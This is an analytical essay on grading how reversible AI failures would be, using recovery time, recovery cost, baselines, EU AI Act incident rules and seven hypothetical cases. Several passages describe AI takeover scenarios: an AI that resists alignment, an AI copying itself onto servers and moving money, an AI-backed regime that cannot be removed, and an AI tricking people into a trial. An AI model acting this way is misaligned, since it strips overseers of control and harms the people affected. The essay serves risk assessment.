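# Measuring how reversible an AI catastrophe would be

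## What it means to grade how reversible an AI failure is

The reversibility of an AI failure is the degree to which people can restore what the failure took away. "Failure" here includes harm from a system that malfunctions, one that pursues goals its makers never intended, and one that does what a malicious user asks. Writers on AI risk rely on reversibility whenever they distinguish between disasters humanity could and could not recover from.

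The field's term for the worst outcomes, existential catastrophe, already includes the distinction. It means an event that destroys most of the value one could expect humanity's future to have. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and his examples: human extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. Extinction is clear enough, but the other two depend on "unrecoverable" and "permanent", and neither word specifies a length of time. A 500-year dark age, for example, eventually ends but is permanent for everyone born into it.

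### The first critical try

The best-known argument that depends on irreversibility comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he argues that people could work out how to build a safe superhuman AI if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, since they would find out which ideas work, as they usually do in science. Researchers can learn a good deal from weak systems because they survive their mistakes. But past some level of capability, he says, an AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the failure. The methods people have by then must therefore work on the "first critical try", and Yudkowsky attributes nearly all of the danger to this requirement.

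He gives several markers of the critical level. One is a system that can design molecular machinery, get onto the internet without permission, and pay someone to mix the ingredients. Another is a system that can hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, restate the argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the period when no AI could kill everyone even if it preferred to, and "After" is the period when one could. All testing happens Before, but the results have to hold After. They compare this to deciding whether to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator. You could first make him the mock dictator of a town, but he would face different temptations there, where the townspeople could still beat him up, than he would in command of the army. Tricking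 a weak AI into believing it could take over would not solve the problem either, they argue, because the test would cover only an AI dim enough to fall for the trick.

In the online discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an alignment researcher (someone who works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) disputes the idea that humanity gets only one try, arguing that there will be many Bobs. One will do an intern's work, a later one will manage a team, and a later one will perhaps run a town. If their motives are bad, the researcher argues, failures will appear and grow well before anyone's life depends on the last Bob. If it all ends badly, the researcher expects that humanity will have "had many shots and missed them all". Another participant replies that the earlier failures only improve the monitoring, which will only really be tested when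 an AI is able to take over, a situation that is hard to fake and that nobody gets to repeat.

That dispute is about how far lessons from small failures apply to large ones. The reply seems right that some extrapolation remains however gradual the progression from small to large, but the argument doesn't show how risky that extrapolation is. Both sides still need to establish where the line falls between failures that leave a chance to correct and failures that do not.

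Yudkowsky draws the line at the far end, at extinction. He writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", so a disaster that kills a billion people still leaves somebody to try again. The supplement adds a second threshold in brackets, by which an AI that can resist attempts to align it has also crossed into After, whether or not it kills anyone. This is a loss of control, in which people are alive but can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system, and it may look quite peaceful. Some cases between the two thresholds are hard to classify. If a few million survivors need five centuries before anyone can build a computer again, it is unclear whether that counts as a second try. The first-critical-try argument requires an answer only for extinction, where the answer is easy, but an assessment that covers the whole range of AI failures requires one for the other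 cases too.

### Severity is a separate question

Severity is how much harm a failure does and how many it affects, regardless of whether anyone can undo it. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, distinguishes severity from irreversibility, which is easily confused with it, using examples of permanent losses too small to justify government precautions, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth or a very small forest with no wildlife. Losing a large forest full of animals can justify precautions because the loss is greater.

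Sunstein, a legal scholar, is tempted to conclude that irreversibility is just one aspect of seriousness, something that makes a harm that already matters more serious. Courts reason similarly about preliminary injunctions, which are orders that halt an activity before trial. The plaintiff must show that the harm is both irreparable and serious.

Severity and reversibility overlap, but they are worth grading separately. A three-year blackout does more total harm than a week-long one, so a full count of the harm already includes part of what makes a failure hard to reverse. Anyone who adds up the harm over all three years and then multiplies by a penalty for irreversibility counts the duration twice. But suppose two cyberattacks each black out a country on the same morning. One has locked the control software, and engineers restart the grid within days. The other has wrecked machinery that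 takes years to replace. On the first evening the two have done equal harm, and the government would badly want to know which one it is facing. A failure can also be irreversible before it has hurt anybody, as when someone posts a dangerous file online and strangers copy it.

### Why a bare yes or no is useless

In a strict sense everything is irreversible because, as Sunstein observes, time runs one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, Jones never gets the afternoon back. A couple who divorce easily will still have been married, and an oil project that starts five years late has withheld five years of oil. Any act is irreversible by definition if it is described narrowly enough, as exactly what happened at exactly that time. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010), a later version of the same analysis, extends the point to public health and medical practice.

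If any permanent loss makes an AI failure irreversible, then a disaster that kills one person falls in the same class as human extinction. So does a software fault that takes up a few engineers' weekend, since they can't get the time back. A test that puts all of these in one class is not useful for comparing them. One can also argue that almost any change is reversible in principle, given unlimited time, energy and money, in which case nearly every failure counts as reversible. Some philosophers have therefore asked whether the notion of irreversibility is empty. Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, answers that a sensible conception of irreversibility escapes this objection, and that there are good reasons to avoid some irreversible losses, including keeping options open under uncertainty and duties to later generations.

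Part of the confusion is that "irreversible" means different things in different fields. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks what kind of thing each applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or also evaluative.

Physicists developed the thermodynamic sense of "irreversible" in the nineteenth century in connection with entropy. It covers every real process on the scale of everyday objects, because none runs perfectly backwards. It is a neutral description that applies even to tea cooling. A doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible usually means something narrower, that no available treatment will restore the function, and this is bad news for the patient. Economists, as Sunstein explains, mean sunk costs. A firm cannot recover the money it spends on advertising, while the buyer of a bond can sell it again.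 An office computer falls in between, because it resells for less than it cost.

The computer is the useful example because it is reversible to a degree, at a price. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) builds a general account on that idea. It defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system". The degrees of reversibility run from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end of the scale. Where a change falls on the scale depends on how long its effects last, how much it costs to revoke the action, and how well something else can substitute for what was lost. Once people have settled what counts as a substitute, they can measure how revocable an action is by the cost of revoking it, which changes over time.

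The proposal avoids an all-or-nothing answer, but someone still has to decide what counts as a substitute. Verbruggen acknowledges that this depends on how much weight people give to the original thing itself relative to the function it served. Sunstein raises the related difficulty that when people call the loss of a species irreversible, they often mean that it was unique and that they never valued it in the way they value money. The cost of repair doesn't capture either of these. Verbruggen also expects cost-benefit analysis to falter on the most complex decisions, where the trade-offs are not monetary.

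Environmental scientists have used the word "irreversible" for decades, mostly without saying what they mean by it. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 scientific articles in which one of the two terms plays a substantial role, and found no explicit definition in 74.7% of them. Some researchers used "irreversible" in a relative sense, for a change that nothing undoes on a timescale people care about, while others used it categorically, for an end such as extinction. The review did not cover AI, but there is little reason to expect writers on AI risk to be clearer without deliberate effort.

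### The four things a grade must fix

A complete claim about reversibility has the form "these people, with these means, can restore this thing to this baseline by this date". If any part is missing, two careful assessors can reach different conclusions from the same facts without either making a mistake.

**What is to be restored.** The grade can depend on Verbruggen's choice between restoring identity and restoring function. A deleted database recovered from a backup meets both standards because the records are the same. After a pandemic, the economy can return to its old size, but the people who died cannot be restored. If the population is still a tenth smaller at that point, output per person is about 11% higher than before, so an assessor who tracks it would report an improvement. The first-critical-try argument instead concerns people's ability to try again, which they could lose without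 a terrible loss of life or keep despite one.

**The baseline** is the state or path with which one compares the recovery. It can be the world just before the failure, or the world as it would have been without the failure. Climate scientists use both. Among the definitions that Buhr and colleagues collected, one requires the climate to return to its initial state, and another requires it to end up within the normal variability of a reference pathway that never overshot its target. The two baselines differ greatly for a growing economy. Suppose world output would have grown by 3% a year, and a disaster sets it back so far that it takes 15 years to regain its old level. Recovery is then complete relative to the earlier level, but output is still about 36% below the path without the disaster, which would have risen by 56% over those 15 years.

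Grading how reversible an AI failure is requires counting human repair and specifying who would do it and with what means. The glossaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, count only recovery through natural processes. That works for an ice sheet, but it would make every failure of software or a power grid irreversible, since neither repairs itself. The outcome also depends on who does the repair. A firm with backups on a separate system can undo a deletion that would put a firm without them out of business. After a collapse, the survivors would have to rebuild with whatever they had left, so today's factories are no guide to how hard rebuilding would be. Decisions depend on whether the people on the spot could repair the damage, not on whether repair is possible in principle.

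Whether a failure counts as reversible depends partly on how long recovery is allowed to take. According to Buhr and colleagues, the glossary of the IPCC's fifth assessment defines a changed state as irreversible if recovery takes substantially longer than the change itself took, while the sixth compares recovery with "the time scale of interest" instead. If we count human repair as recovery for now, a fault that does its damage in ten seconds and takes three days to repair is irreversible under the older definition, because the repair takes about 26,000 times as long as the damage. Under the newer definition, it is reversible if the timescale of interest is a year. Because software acts fast, the older definition would classify nearly every failure an AI could cause as irreversible.

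The newer rule leaves the timescale open, and choosing it is partly an ethical decision. Two influential studies of climate tipping points in the same review distinguish a political time horizon of less than 100 years from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A change that takes 500 years to undo would count as reversible only on the ethical horizon. Buhr and colleagues want authors to state whose interest the timescale reflects, and think the choice should be open to democratic debate.

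### Four measures

With those four settings in place, an assessor still has to choose what to count. There are four main candidates.

- Recovery time is the time from a failure until a chosen indicator is back at its baseline.
- Recovery cost is the least that people must spend, in money or other resources, to restore the baseline by means actually available to them.
- The share of reachable options is the fraction of the states of the world people could have brought about before the failure that they can still bring about after it.
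- The permanent loss of future value is the part of expected future value, the probability-weighted average of how good the whole future may turn out to be, that the failure removes for good.

The first two measures are close to Verbruggen's duration and revoking cost. Counting options reflects economists' interest in flexibility, and counting future value is the natural measure for anyone who starts from existential catastrophe. Each measure treats reversibility as a matter of degree. A failure beyond a chosen threshold is effectively irreversible on that measure, even if restoration remains possible in principle.

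### The seven cases

Comparing the measures requires applying each one to the same failures. The seven failures below and their numbers are invented, and the numbers are fixed inputs, not forecasts.

| Case | What happens | What follows | Money figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Deleted database | An AI agent deletes a company's database | Staff restore it in 3 days | $2 million |
| 2. Destroyed transformers | An AI-caused failure destroys large power transformers | Electricity supply returns after 3 years | $300 billion |
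| 3. Published weights | Someone publishes the weights of a dangerous model | No harm yet, and no way to recall the copies | None |
| 4. Pandemic | An AI-designed pandemic kills 10% of humanity | World output regains its old level in 15 years | $50 trillion |
| 5. Collapse | A collapse kills 99% of humanity | Industrial society has a 95% chance of returning, after about 500 years | $500 trillion |
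| 6. Comfortable regime | An AI-backed world regime takes power, and nobody can remove it | Life is comfortable and output keeps growing, but half of future value is gone | None |
| 7. Extinction | Humanity dies out | Nothing follows for humanity | $550 trillion |

Transformers raise and lower the voltage on a grid. In the hypothetical transformer case, so many large ones fail at once that replacing them takes years. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model, so the publisher can't undo the release by deleting the original. This case is the clearest example of a failure that is irreversible but has caused no harm so far.

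With about eight billion people alive, the pandemic kills some 800 million and the collapse leaves around 80 million survivors. The collapse's 500-year recovery time applies only if rebuilding succeeds. In the remaining 5% of outcomes industrial society never returns, which any single recovery time leaves out. The regime is a case of lock-in, a situation that the people in it can no longer change, though nothing in its economic statistics would look like a disaster.

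Extinction has no repair cost, because nobody would be left to pay for repairs or benefit from them. The $550 trillion figure is a placeholder for use in calculations that need a monetary value, and it is only 10% higher than the figure for the collapse.

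## Recovery time

Recovery time runs from a failure until a chosen indicator is back within a stated margin of its baseline. To put this exactly, let Q(t) be the indicator t years after the failure (world output, say, or the share of homes with electricity) and let B(t) be the baseline at the same moment. If the assessor accepts a margin m, recovery time is the first moment, once the indicator has fallen out of the margin, at which

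Q(t) ≥ (1 − m) × B(t)

Recovery time is zero for an indicator that never falls outside the margin and infinite for one that falls outside it and never returns.

The choice of margin can change the measured recovery time by years, because many recoveries slow down toward the end. Suppose a shortfall starts at 60% and halves every two years. Recovery takes about seven years with a margin of 5% and almost twelve with a margin of 1%. With no margin, recovery is never complete, because the shortfall never reaches zero.

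Using the first such moment creates another problem, because a power grid that comes back for one afternoon and then fails again would count as recovered. An assessor who worries about relapses can require the indicator to stay within the margin for, say, a year before counting the recovery.

### How deep as well as how long

Recovery time leaves out how far the indicator fell. Earthquake engineers have a standard way of putting that back in. In 2003 Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed adding up the shortfall in a community's infrastructure over the whole recovery:

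loss = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from the earthquake to full recovery

Here Q(t) is the quality of the infrastructure as a percentage of full function. On a graph of quality against time, a sudden drop followed by a steady climb outlines a triangle, which engineers call the resilience triangle. Its height is the initial drop, its base is the recovery time, and its area is the total loss.

Take two economies, one that loses 10% of its output and one that loses 60%. Both recover in a straight line over ten years, so their recovery times are identical. The first loses ½ × 0.1 × 10 = 0.5 years of output, and the second loses ½ × 0.6 × 10 = 3 years of output, six times as much. (This ignores growth, and it counts a loss in the tenth year the same as a loss in the first.)

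The area mostly measures severity, though, so it can't replace the recovery time, which is the base of the triangle. A 10% loss that takes 60 years to make up also amounts to three years of lost output, so someone who knew only the area could not tell a deep ten-year slump from a shallow 60-year one.

Another way to use both depth and duration is to set a threshold on each. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether some future technology could make the devastation of civilisation almost certain unless governments changed drastically. He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or as a fall of more than 50% in world GDP that lasts more than a decade. He deliberately sets this bar below existential catastrophe, because he thinks even people who dislike the idea of far more surveillance or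 a world government would accept them to prevent something well short of extinction.

The output threshold is stricter than it looks. An economy that loses everything and recovers in a straight line is back to half its old level midway through, so a total loss meets the threshold only if recovery takes more than 20 years. The pandemic, one of the seven cases, takes 15 years to recover from. If that recovery runs in a straight line, the pandemic doesn't meet the output threshold however far output fell, and its death toll of 10% is below the threshold for deaths. It would still be odd to deny that 800 million deaths devastated civilisation, and the phrase "at least as bad as" perhaps leaves room to argue that the deaths and the lost output together are enough.

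Bostrom's threshold also depends on how long output stays below a set level, which differs from how long full recovery takes. A world whose output returned to 55% of its old level after eight years and then stayed there permanently would not meet the criterion for lost output, even though it never fully recovered.

### The assessor's horizon

An assessor who uses recovery time to call a failure irreversible needs a cutoff. The current IPCC glossary calls a change irreversible if recovery takes "substantially longer than the time scale of interest", so the cutoff depends on who is asking. If "substantially longer" means more than twice as long, and people's own repairs count as recovery, the four cases with a finite recovery time are classified as follows.

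| Horizon | Deleted database (3 days) | Blackout (3 years) | Pandemic (15 years) | Collapse (500 years, if it ends) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Irreversible | Irreversible | Irreversible | Irreversible |
| 1 year | Reversible | Irreversible | Irreversible | Irreversible |
| 5 years | Reversible | Reversible | Irreversible | Irreversible |
| 100 years | Reversible | Reversible | Reversible | Irreversible |
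| 1,000 years | Reversible | Reversible | Reversible | Reversible |

The rows show the same failures over different time horizons. A company that has to pay wages tomorrow has a one-day horizon, so for its purposes the loss of the database is irreversible. A finance minister facing an election in five years would call the blackout reversible and the pandemic irreversible.

The longer someone's time horizon, the fewer failures they will call irreversible. People who care most about the distant future are therefore the most likely to call a 500-year dark age reversible. This fits the usual definition of existential catastrophe, which excludes a collapse that humanity recovers from with its prospects intact. An assessor can avoid much of the confusion by publishing both the recovery time and the horizon, so that readers with a different horizon can work out their own label.

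### What counts as irreversible in EU law

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. High-risk systems are those for sensitive uses, such as running infrastructure or screening job applicants. One kind of serious incident is a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. Under Article 73, a provider has two days to report such a disruption after learning of it, compared with ten days for a death and fifteen for most other serious incidents.

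The Act leaves "irreversible" undefined. In September 2025 the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* listed the circumstances that providers should take into account:

- Restoring service requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, or the disruption destroyed specialised equipment that is not readily available.
- The disruption contaminated water, soil or air.
- Essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, are lost or corrupted, and nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct them.
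- A critical node, such as a rail junction or a power substation, is permanently out of action, and repairing or replacing it would take years.
- A satellite is gone, and replacing it typically takes years.

The Commission uses "permanently" loosely in the item on critical nodes, treating a wait of years as close enough, so a substation that comes back after three years would count. This is effective irreversibility with a threshold on recovery time, though the Commission gives no exact number. The item on records depends on whether anyone can ever restore them, however long that takes. The item on rebuilding mentions no period either, so on its face it would cover a pumping station that builders could put back up in six weeks. The Commission presents the list as things to consider, so presumably no single item settles the matter.

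The Commission's definition requires a disruption to be both serious and irreversible. A disruption is serious if, for example, it threatens lives or destroys key infrastructure. A deadly national blackout that ended after a week would not meet the definition because it was reversed, though the deaths would trigger the ten-day rule.

A provider has only two days to judge whether recovery will take years, so it has to forecast the recovery time rather than observe it. The Commission says a provider that can't yet tell should send an initial report anyway, and Article 73 lets that report be incomplete. This seems right for a reporting rule, because a false alarm creates only some paperwork. It would be harder to defend for a more disruptive response, such as switching off every copy of the software involved.

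The guidance would apply less to infrastructure than its examples suggest. For AI systems that help run electricity, gas, heating, water, road traffic or digital infrastructure, the Commission says that other EU laws already require incident reports, so the AI Act's duty covers only violations of fundamental rights. Those other laws require a first notice within 24 hours of a significant disruption, whether or not it is reversible. The tests for irreversibility would then matter mainly when some other high-risk system disrupts infrastructure. This seems to conflict with another passage, which says that a severe disruption reported under one of those laws is also a serious incident under the AI Act if it is irreversible.

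As far as public documents show, the Commission had also not published a final version of the guidance by early December 2026, sixteen months after the deadline that Article 73 set. The notice that came with the draft, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), invited comments until 7 November 2025. In its summary, *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

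It is also hard to say when the reporting duty in Article 73 starts. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, did not change the article's starting date, and a timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* shows the duty in force from 2 August 2026. But the duty binds only providers of high-risk systems. In the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those rules apply, it is hard to see which providers the duty binds. Systems already on the market by those dates mostly stay outside the rules unless their design changes significantly.

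### Earlier level or earlier trend

Recovery time depends on the baseline used to define recovery. When a substation is replaced, the baseline is fairly obviously the grid as it was before the damage. A growing economy can be compared with either its earlier level of output or its earlier trend. If growth slows but output never falls, there is a loss to recover from only when the baseline is the trend.

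*The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* (Hsiang and Jina, 2014) reconstructs every country's exposure to every tropical cyclone from 1950 to 2008, using weather observations from the ground, ships, aircraft and satellites. It compares each country's growth with its own growth in the years just before and after a storm. Because a cyclone's timing and path are nearly random with respect to a country's economy, the storm probably caused any consistent difference in growth.

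They tested four hypotheses about what happens to income after a disaster. Under "creative destruction", growth speeds up for a while as people replace what they lost and aid arrives. Under "build back better", growth slows at first, but newer equipment eventually leaves the country richer than it would have been. Under "recovery to trend", growth rebounds until income rejoins its old path. Under "no recovery", income may keep growing but stays below that path. Measuring recovery against the earlier trend rather than the earlier level makes a lasting difference only under "no recovery", because in the other cases income ends up at or above both.

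The data best supported the hypothesis that incomes do not recover after a cyclone. Growth was slightly lower for about fifteen years and did not rebound within twenty. Twenty years after a storm at the 90th percentile of severity, income per person was 7.4% below its earlier trend, a loss equal to 3.7 years of average development. At the 99th percentile, the gap was 14.9%. The pattern held in both rich and poor countries.

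The figures imply normal growth of about 2% a year. A 7.4% loss spread evenly over fifteen years lowers that by about half a percentage point, so income on this smoothed path never falls below its pre-storm level. Recovery time measured against that level is therefore zero, compared with more than twenty years when measured against the trend. By the end of the period the country is roughly 40% richer than before the storm, and Hsiang and Jina remark that a casual observer would be unlikely to notice the loss.

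The small losses also accumulate. A storm year one standard deviation worse than usual lowers later income by 3.6%. After five such years, if none of the damage fades, a country's income is about 17% lower than it would otherwise have been. Someone who compared income only with its level just before each storm might conclude that the country recovered every time. The accumulated loss from a series of modest AI failures could go unnoticed in the same way.

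The trend baseline captures more of the loss but is harder to estimate. Hsiang and Jina could estimate it from thousands of storms, with unaffected countries for comparison. A worldwide AI catastrophe would happen once and leave no unaffected countries to compare, so an assessor would have to assume a growth rate, and a small error in it would compound. Assuming 3% growth where 2% was right would make the baseline about 16% too high after 15 years. The cyclone findings also may not apply to such a catastrophe, since a country hit by a storm can buy supplies and get aid from places that the storm missed.

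### Slow or never

Hsiang and Jina write that incomes remain "permanently lower" than they would have been, but the long run in their study is twenty years. Inferring a permanent loss from one that has lasted twenty years is a large step, and it would be just as large after an AI catastrophe.

If recovery has a fixed chance p of happening each year, the probability of no recovery after n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1% yearly chance, the probability of no recovery after a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Recovery is eventually certain in this model, with an average wait of 100 years, but more than a third of cases would look permanent to anyone who checked after a century.

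Suppose an observer initially thinks a loss is equally likely to be permanent or to have this 1% chance of ending each year. Each year without recovery is slight evidence that the loss is permanent, and Bayes' rule gives the updated probability.

| Years without recovery | Chance of such a wait if the loss is recoverable | Updated probability that the loss is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 53% |
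| 20 | 82% | 55% |
| 100 | 37% | 73% |
| 300 | 5% | 95% |

After twenty years the observer has learned almost nothing, and it takes three centuries to become 95% sure. While anyone could still act on the answer, observation alone cannot distinguish a delayed recovery from a permanent loss, so an assessor has to rely on knowing what is blocking the recovery. A wait caused by a queue at a transformer factory will end, but there is much less reason to expect an end if the obstacle is a government that can detect and stop every attempt to replace it.

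The yearly chance of recovery probably wouldn't stay fixed. It could rise as survivors relearn old techniques, or fall as skilled people die and their records decay. Suppose it starts at 1% and shrinks by a fiftieth each year. The chance that recovery never comes is then about 61%, even though recovery remains possible every year and there is no date on which the loss becomes permanent.

This also makes the average recovery time a poor summary. If there is any chance that recovery never comes, the average is infinite, whether that chance is 5% or one in a million. For the collapse among the seven cases, giving the 95% chance of recovery alongside the typical 500-year wait is more informative. More generally, an assessor can state the probability of recovery by each of several dates.

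### The blackout and the comfortable regime

The destroyed transformers are a nearly ideal case for this measure. The indicator is obvious, and the baseline hardly changes in three years. The delay comes mostly from manufacturing, which engineers can estimate from order books, so a forecast made on the second day might be roughly right. The measure also reflects preparation, because a country that had stored spare transformers would recover sooner.

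Even here, the answer depends on the chosen margin, definition and time horizon. If engineers reroute power so that 90% of homes have electricity after a year, while the rest wait for new transformers, recovery takes one year with a 10% margin and three years with a 1% margin. Under the Commission's draft, the outage would probably count as irreversible, because it fits the descriptions of specialised equipment and of substations that take years to replace. An assessor with a hundred-year horizon would call it temporary. Restoring power does not reverse the deaths caused by hospitals losing it, so an assessor has to record those deaths under severity.

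The measure works much less well for the comfortable regime, a world government that nobody can remove. Output never falls, so recovery time is zero, compared with three days for the deleted database, which a few employees can fix. Measured by output, the regime is therefore easier to recover from than the software accident. Changing the baseline to the earlier trend doesn't help, as long as output grows as fast as it would have without the regime.

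Changing the indicator helps. If the assessor tracks whether people could still replace their rulers, people lose that ability when the regime takes power and never regain it, so recovery time is infinite. But to choose that indicator, the assessor must already have decided that this ability is what the regime took away. Tracking everything and reporting the slowest recovery wouldn't solve the problem, because any failure that killed someone would then have an infinite recovery time too.

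The same problem arises earlier with the published weights. Their release doesn't reduce output, so recovery time measured by output is zero from the day of release until somebody misuses the model. But the number of copies outside the developer's control may never return to zero. An assessor who tracked only output would first notice this loss of control when somebody used one of those copies to do damage.

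## Recovery cost

Recovery cost measures what it takes to restore the baseline in resources instead of time. Let A be the set of repair plans actually available to the people affected, and let C(a) be the money and other resources that plan a uses up:

recovery cost = the smallest C(a) among the plans in A that restore the baseline

If no plan in A restores the baseline, however much people spend, the recovery cost is infinite and the failure is strictly irreversible on this measure. The baseline has to describe what people had or could do before the failure, rather than every detail of the past, because no amount of money could restore all of those details.

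The definition uses the least cost because people often overspend. If a company pays consultants $10 million for a repair that its own staff could have done for $2 million, the extra spending does not make the failure harder to reverse. The definition counts only available methods, so a technique that engineers hope to invent in twenty years does not lower the cost today.

Spending more can often speed up recovery. In one of the seven cases, replacing the destroyed transformers takes three years and costs $300 billion. A government might restore power in two years, perhaps for $400 billion, by outbidding foreign utilities and paying factories to run all night. A recovery cost is therefore incomplete without a deadline, or at least the recovery time that goes with it.

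### Stopping, restoring and compensating

Suppose an AI system that runs a chemical plant opens the wrong valve, and solvent leaks into the groundwater under a town of 2,000 households. A worker can close the valve by hand for $50 in wages. Cleaning the groundwater takes decades of pumping and filtering and costs $400 million. The company could instead leave the groundwater dirty and pay each household $20,000 for its home's lost value, or $40 million in total.

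If the baseline is clean groundwater, the recovery cost is $400 million. The other two amounts could also be called costs of dealing with the leak, but spending $50 only stops further harm, and spending $40 million compensates people for a loss that remains.

International lawyers draw similar distinctions. According to a United Nations record of a debate in the International Law Commission, which drafts rules for states, the commission's special rapporteur distinguished cessation, which stops an ongoing injury, from restitution, which undoes a past one. Article 35 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires a state that broke international law to restore the earlier situation, unless this is materially impossible or the burden is out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution over compensation. The exception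 for disproportionate burdens sets a threshold for effective irreversibility. If the townspeople would be about as happy with $40 million as with clean groundwater, a tribunal applying the same rule to the leak would probably not order the clean-up.

Stopping the harm can cost more than repairing the damage. If an AI system has copied itself onto thousands of servers and moved money between bank accounts, the banks may be able to reverse the transfers with a few ledger entries, but removing the copies could mean replacing machines that hospitals rely on. Delay makes removal harder. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk.

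Compensation also transfers resources, whereas repair uses them up. When the chemical company pays the households $40 million, the groundwater is no cleaner. This can be fair to the victims as long as someone unaffected by the loss can pay, but after a worldwide catastrophe, everyone may be affected.

### Whether money can make good a loss

American courts treat a harm as irreparable when money cannot compensate for it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *eBay Inc. et al. v. MercExchange, L. L. C* (2006), a patent case, sets out a four-part test for a permanent injunction, which is a lasting order to do or stop doing something. The plaintiff must show that the injury is irreparable, that remedies such as money damages would not adequately compensate for it, that the balance of hardships favours an injunction, and that the order would not harm the public interest.

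The size of a loss doesn't determine whether it is reparable. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Resource Manual*, a purely financial injury is not irreparable. A bank's loss of $5 billion can therefore be reparable even though a family's loss of its only photographs is not. Rendleman, in *The Inadequate Remedy at Law Prerequisite for an Injunction*, calls an injury irreparable by money when nobody can measure, compensate, restore or repair it. Perell, in *The Interlocutory Injunction and Irreparable Harm*, traces the idea of irreparable harm to an old principle that courts of equity, which issued injunctions, would not act if the ordinary legal remedy was adequate.

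Boudreaux (2025) explains in *Incoherent Law of Env't Injunctions* that judges deciding on a preliminary injunction also consider whether irreparable harm would occur before the final judgment. Boudreaux argues that the Supreme Court conflated the standards for preliminary and permanent injunctions in *eBay*.

Courts are mostly concerned with compensation, so their test for whether a loss is reparable is a poor substitute for recovery cost. If a shop loses a Christmas season of sales, damages equal to the lost profit leave its owner no worse off. Courts therefore treat the loss as reparable, even though the season can't be restored.

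Courts may also find a purely financial loss irreparable because the person who caused it could not pay. An article in Inside Counsel (2010) describes a 2006 case about a departing employee who seemed unlikely to be able to pay very large damages. Neither the employee nor the new employer had offered a bond, and the appeals court overturned a lower court's refusal to grant an injunction. Sidak, in *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?*, accepts this reasoning but points out that bankruptcy law and corporate takeovers already deal with firms that have too little capital. That answer is reasonable for an ordinary business dispute but less reassuring for a catastrophe, since bankruptcy only divides up what a failed firm has left.

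### The capacity left after the failure

The same bill can be trivial for one payer and ruinous for another, so an assessor should compare the recovery cost with what people can still spare after the failure:

relative cost = recovery cost ÷ remaining capacity to pay

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cite an estimate that Hurricane Maria did $90 billion of damage to Puerto Rico in 2017, or 87% of the island's yearly output. The same amount would be about 0.3% of the United States' yearly output of $29.18 trillion.

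An earlier draft of the rule on restitution, in a United Nations report, excused a state if restitution would seriously jeopardise its political independence or its economy. Article 35 omits that exception. An assessor who wants to know whether recovery will happen must still consider the state's capacity to make restitution, though there may be good reasons not to excuse a guilty state for lacking it.

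Companies run out of money much sooner than states do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on AI developers, assumes that insurers could feasibly cover most or all of a loss of about $20 billion. A developer that cannot pay for the harm it causes is "judgment-proof" and has too little reason to be careful. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, calls some catastrophes "practically noncompensable" because the award would bankrupt the company or the courts would no longer be working.

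Weil would charge developers for part of the risk before a catastrophe happens, through extra damages after small accidents that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system tricks 100 people into joining a clinical trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss would be $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million. He acknowledges that this approach works badly if small accidents are unlikely to come before a catastrophe. The extra damages would also make developers more careful without making a catastrophe cheaper to repair.

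The collapse, one of the seven cases, shows how far the capacity to pay for recovery can fall. Repairing the damage costs $500 trillion. Today's world produces about $111 trillion a year and could pay that in 45 years by setting aside a tenth of its output. If each of the 80 million survivors produces $1,000 a year, a tenth of their output is $8 billion a year, and they would need 62,500 years.

That calculation assumes that the survivors never get richer. If their output grows by 1.4% a year, they cover the bill in about 490 years. Doubling the bill to $1,000 trillion adds only 50 years, compared with 62,500 without growth. For a very deep collapse, whether the survivors' economy can grow matters far more than the exact size of the bill. The dollar figure is also unreliable because it uses prices from a world that still has factories and shops.

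### The price of losing control

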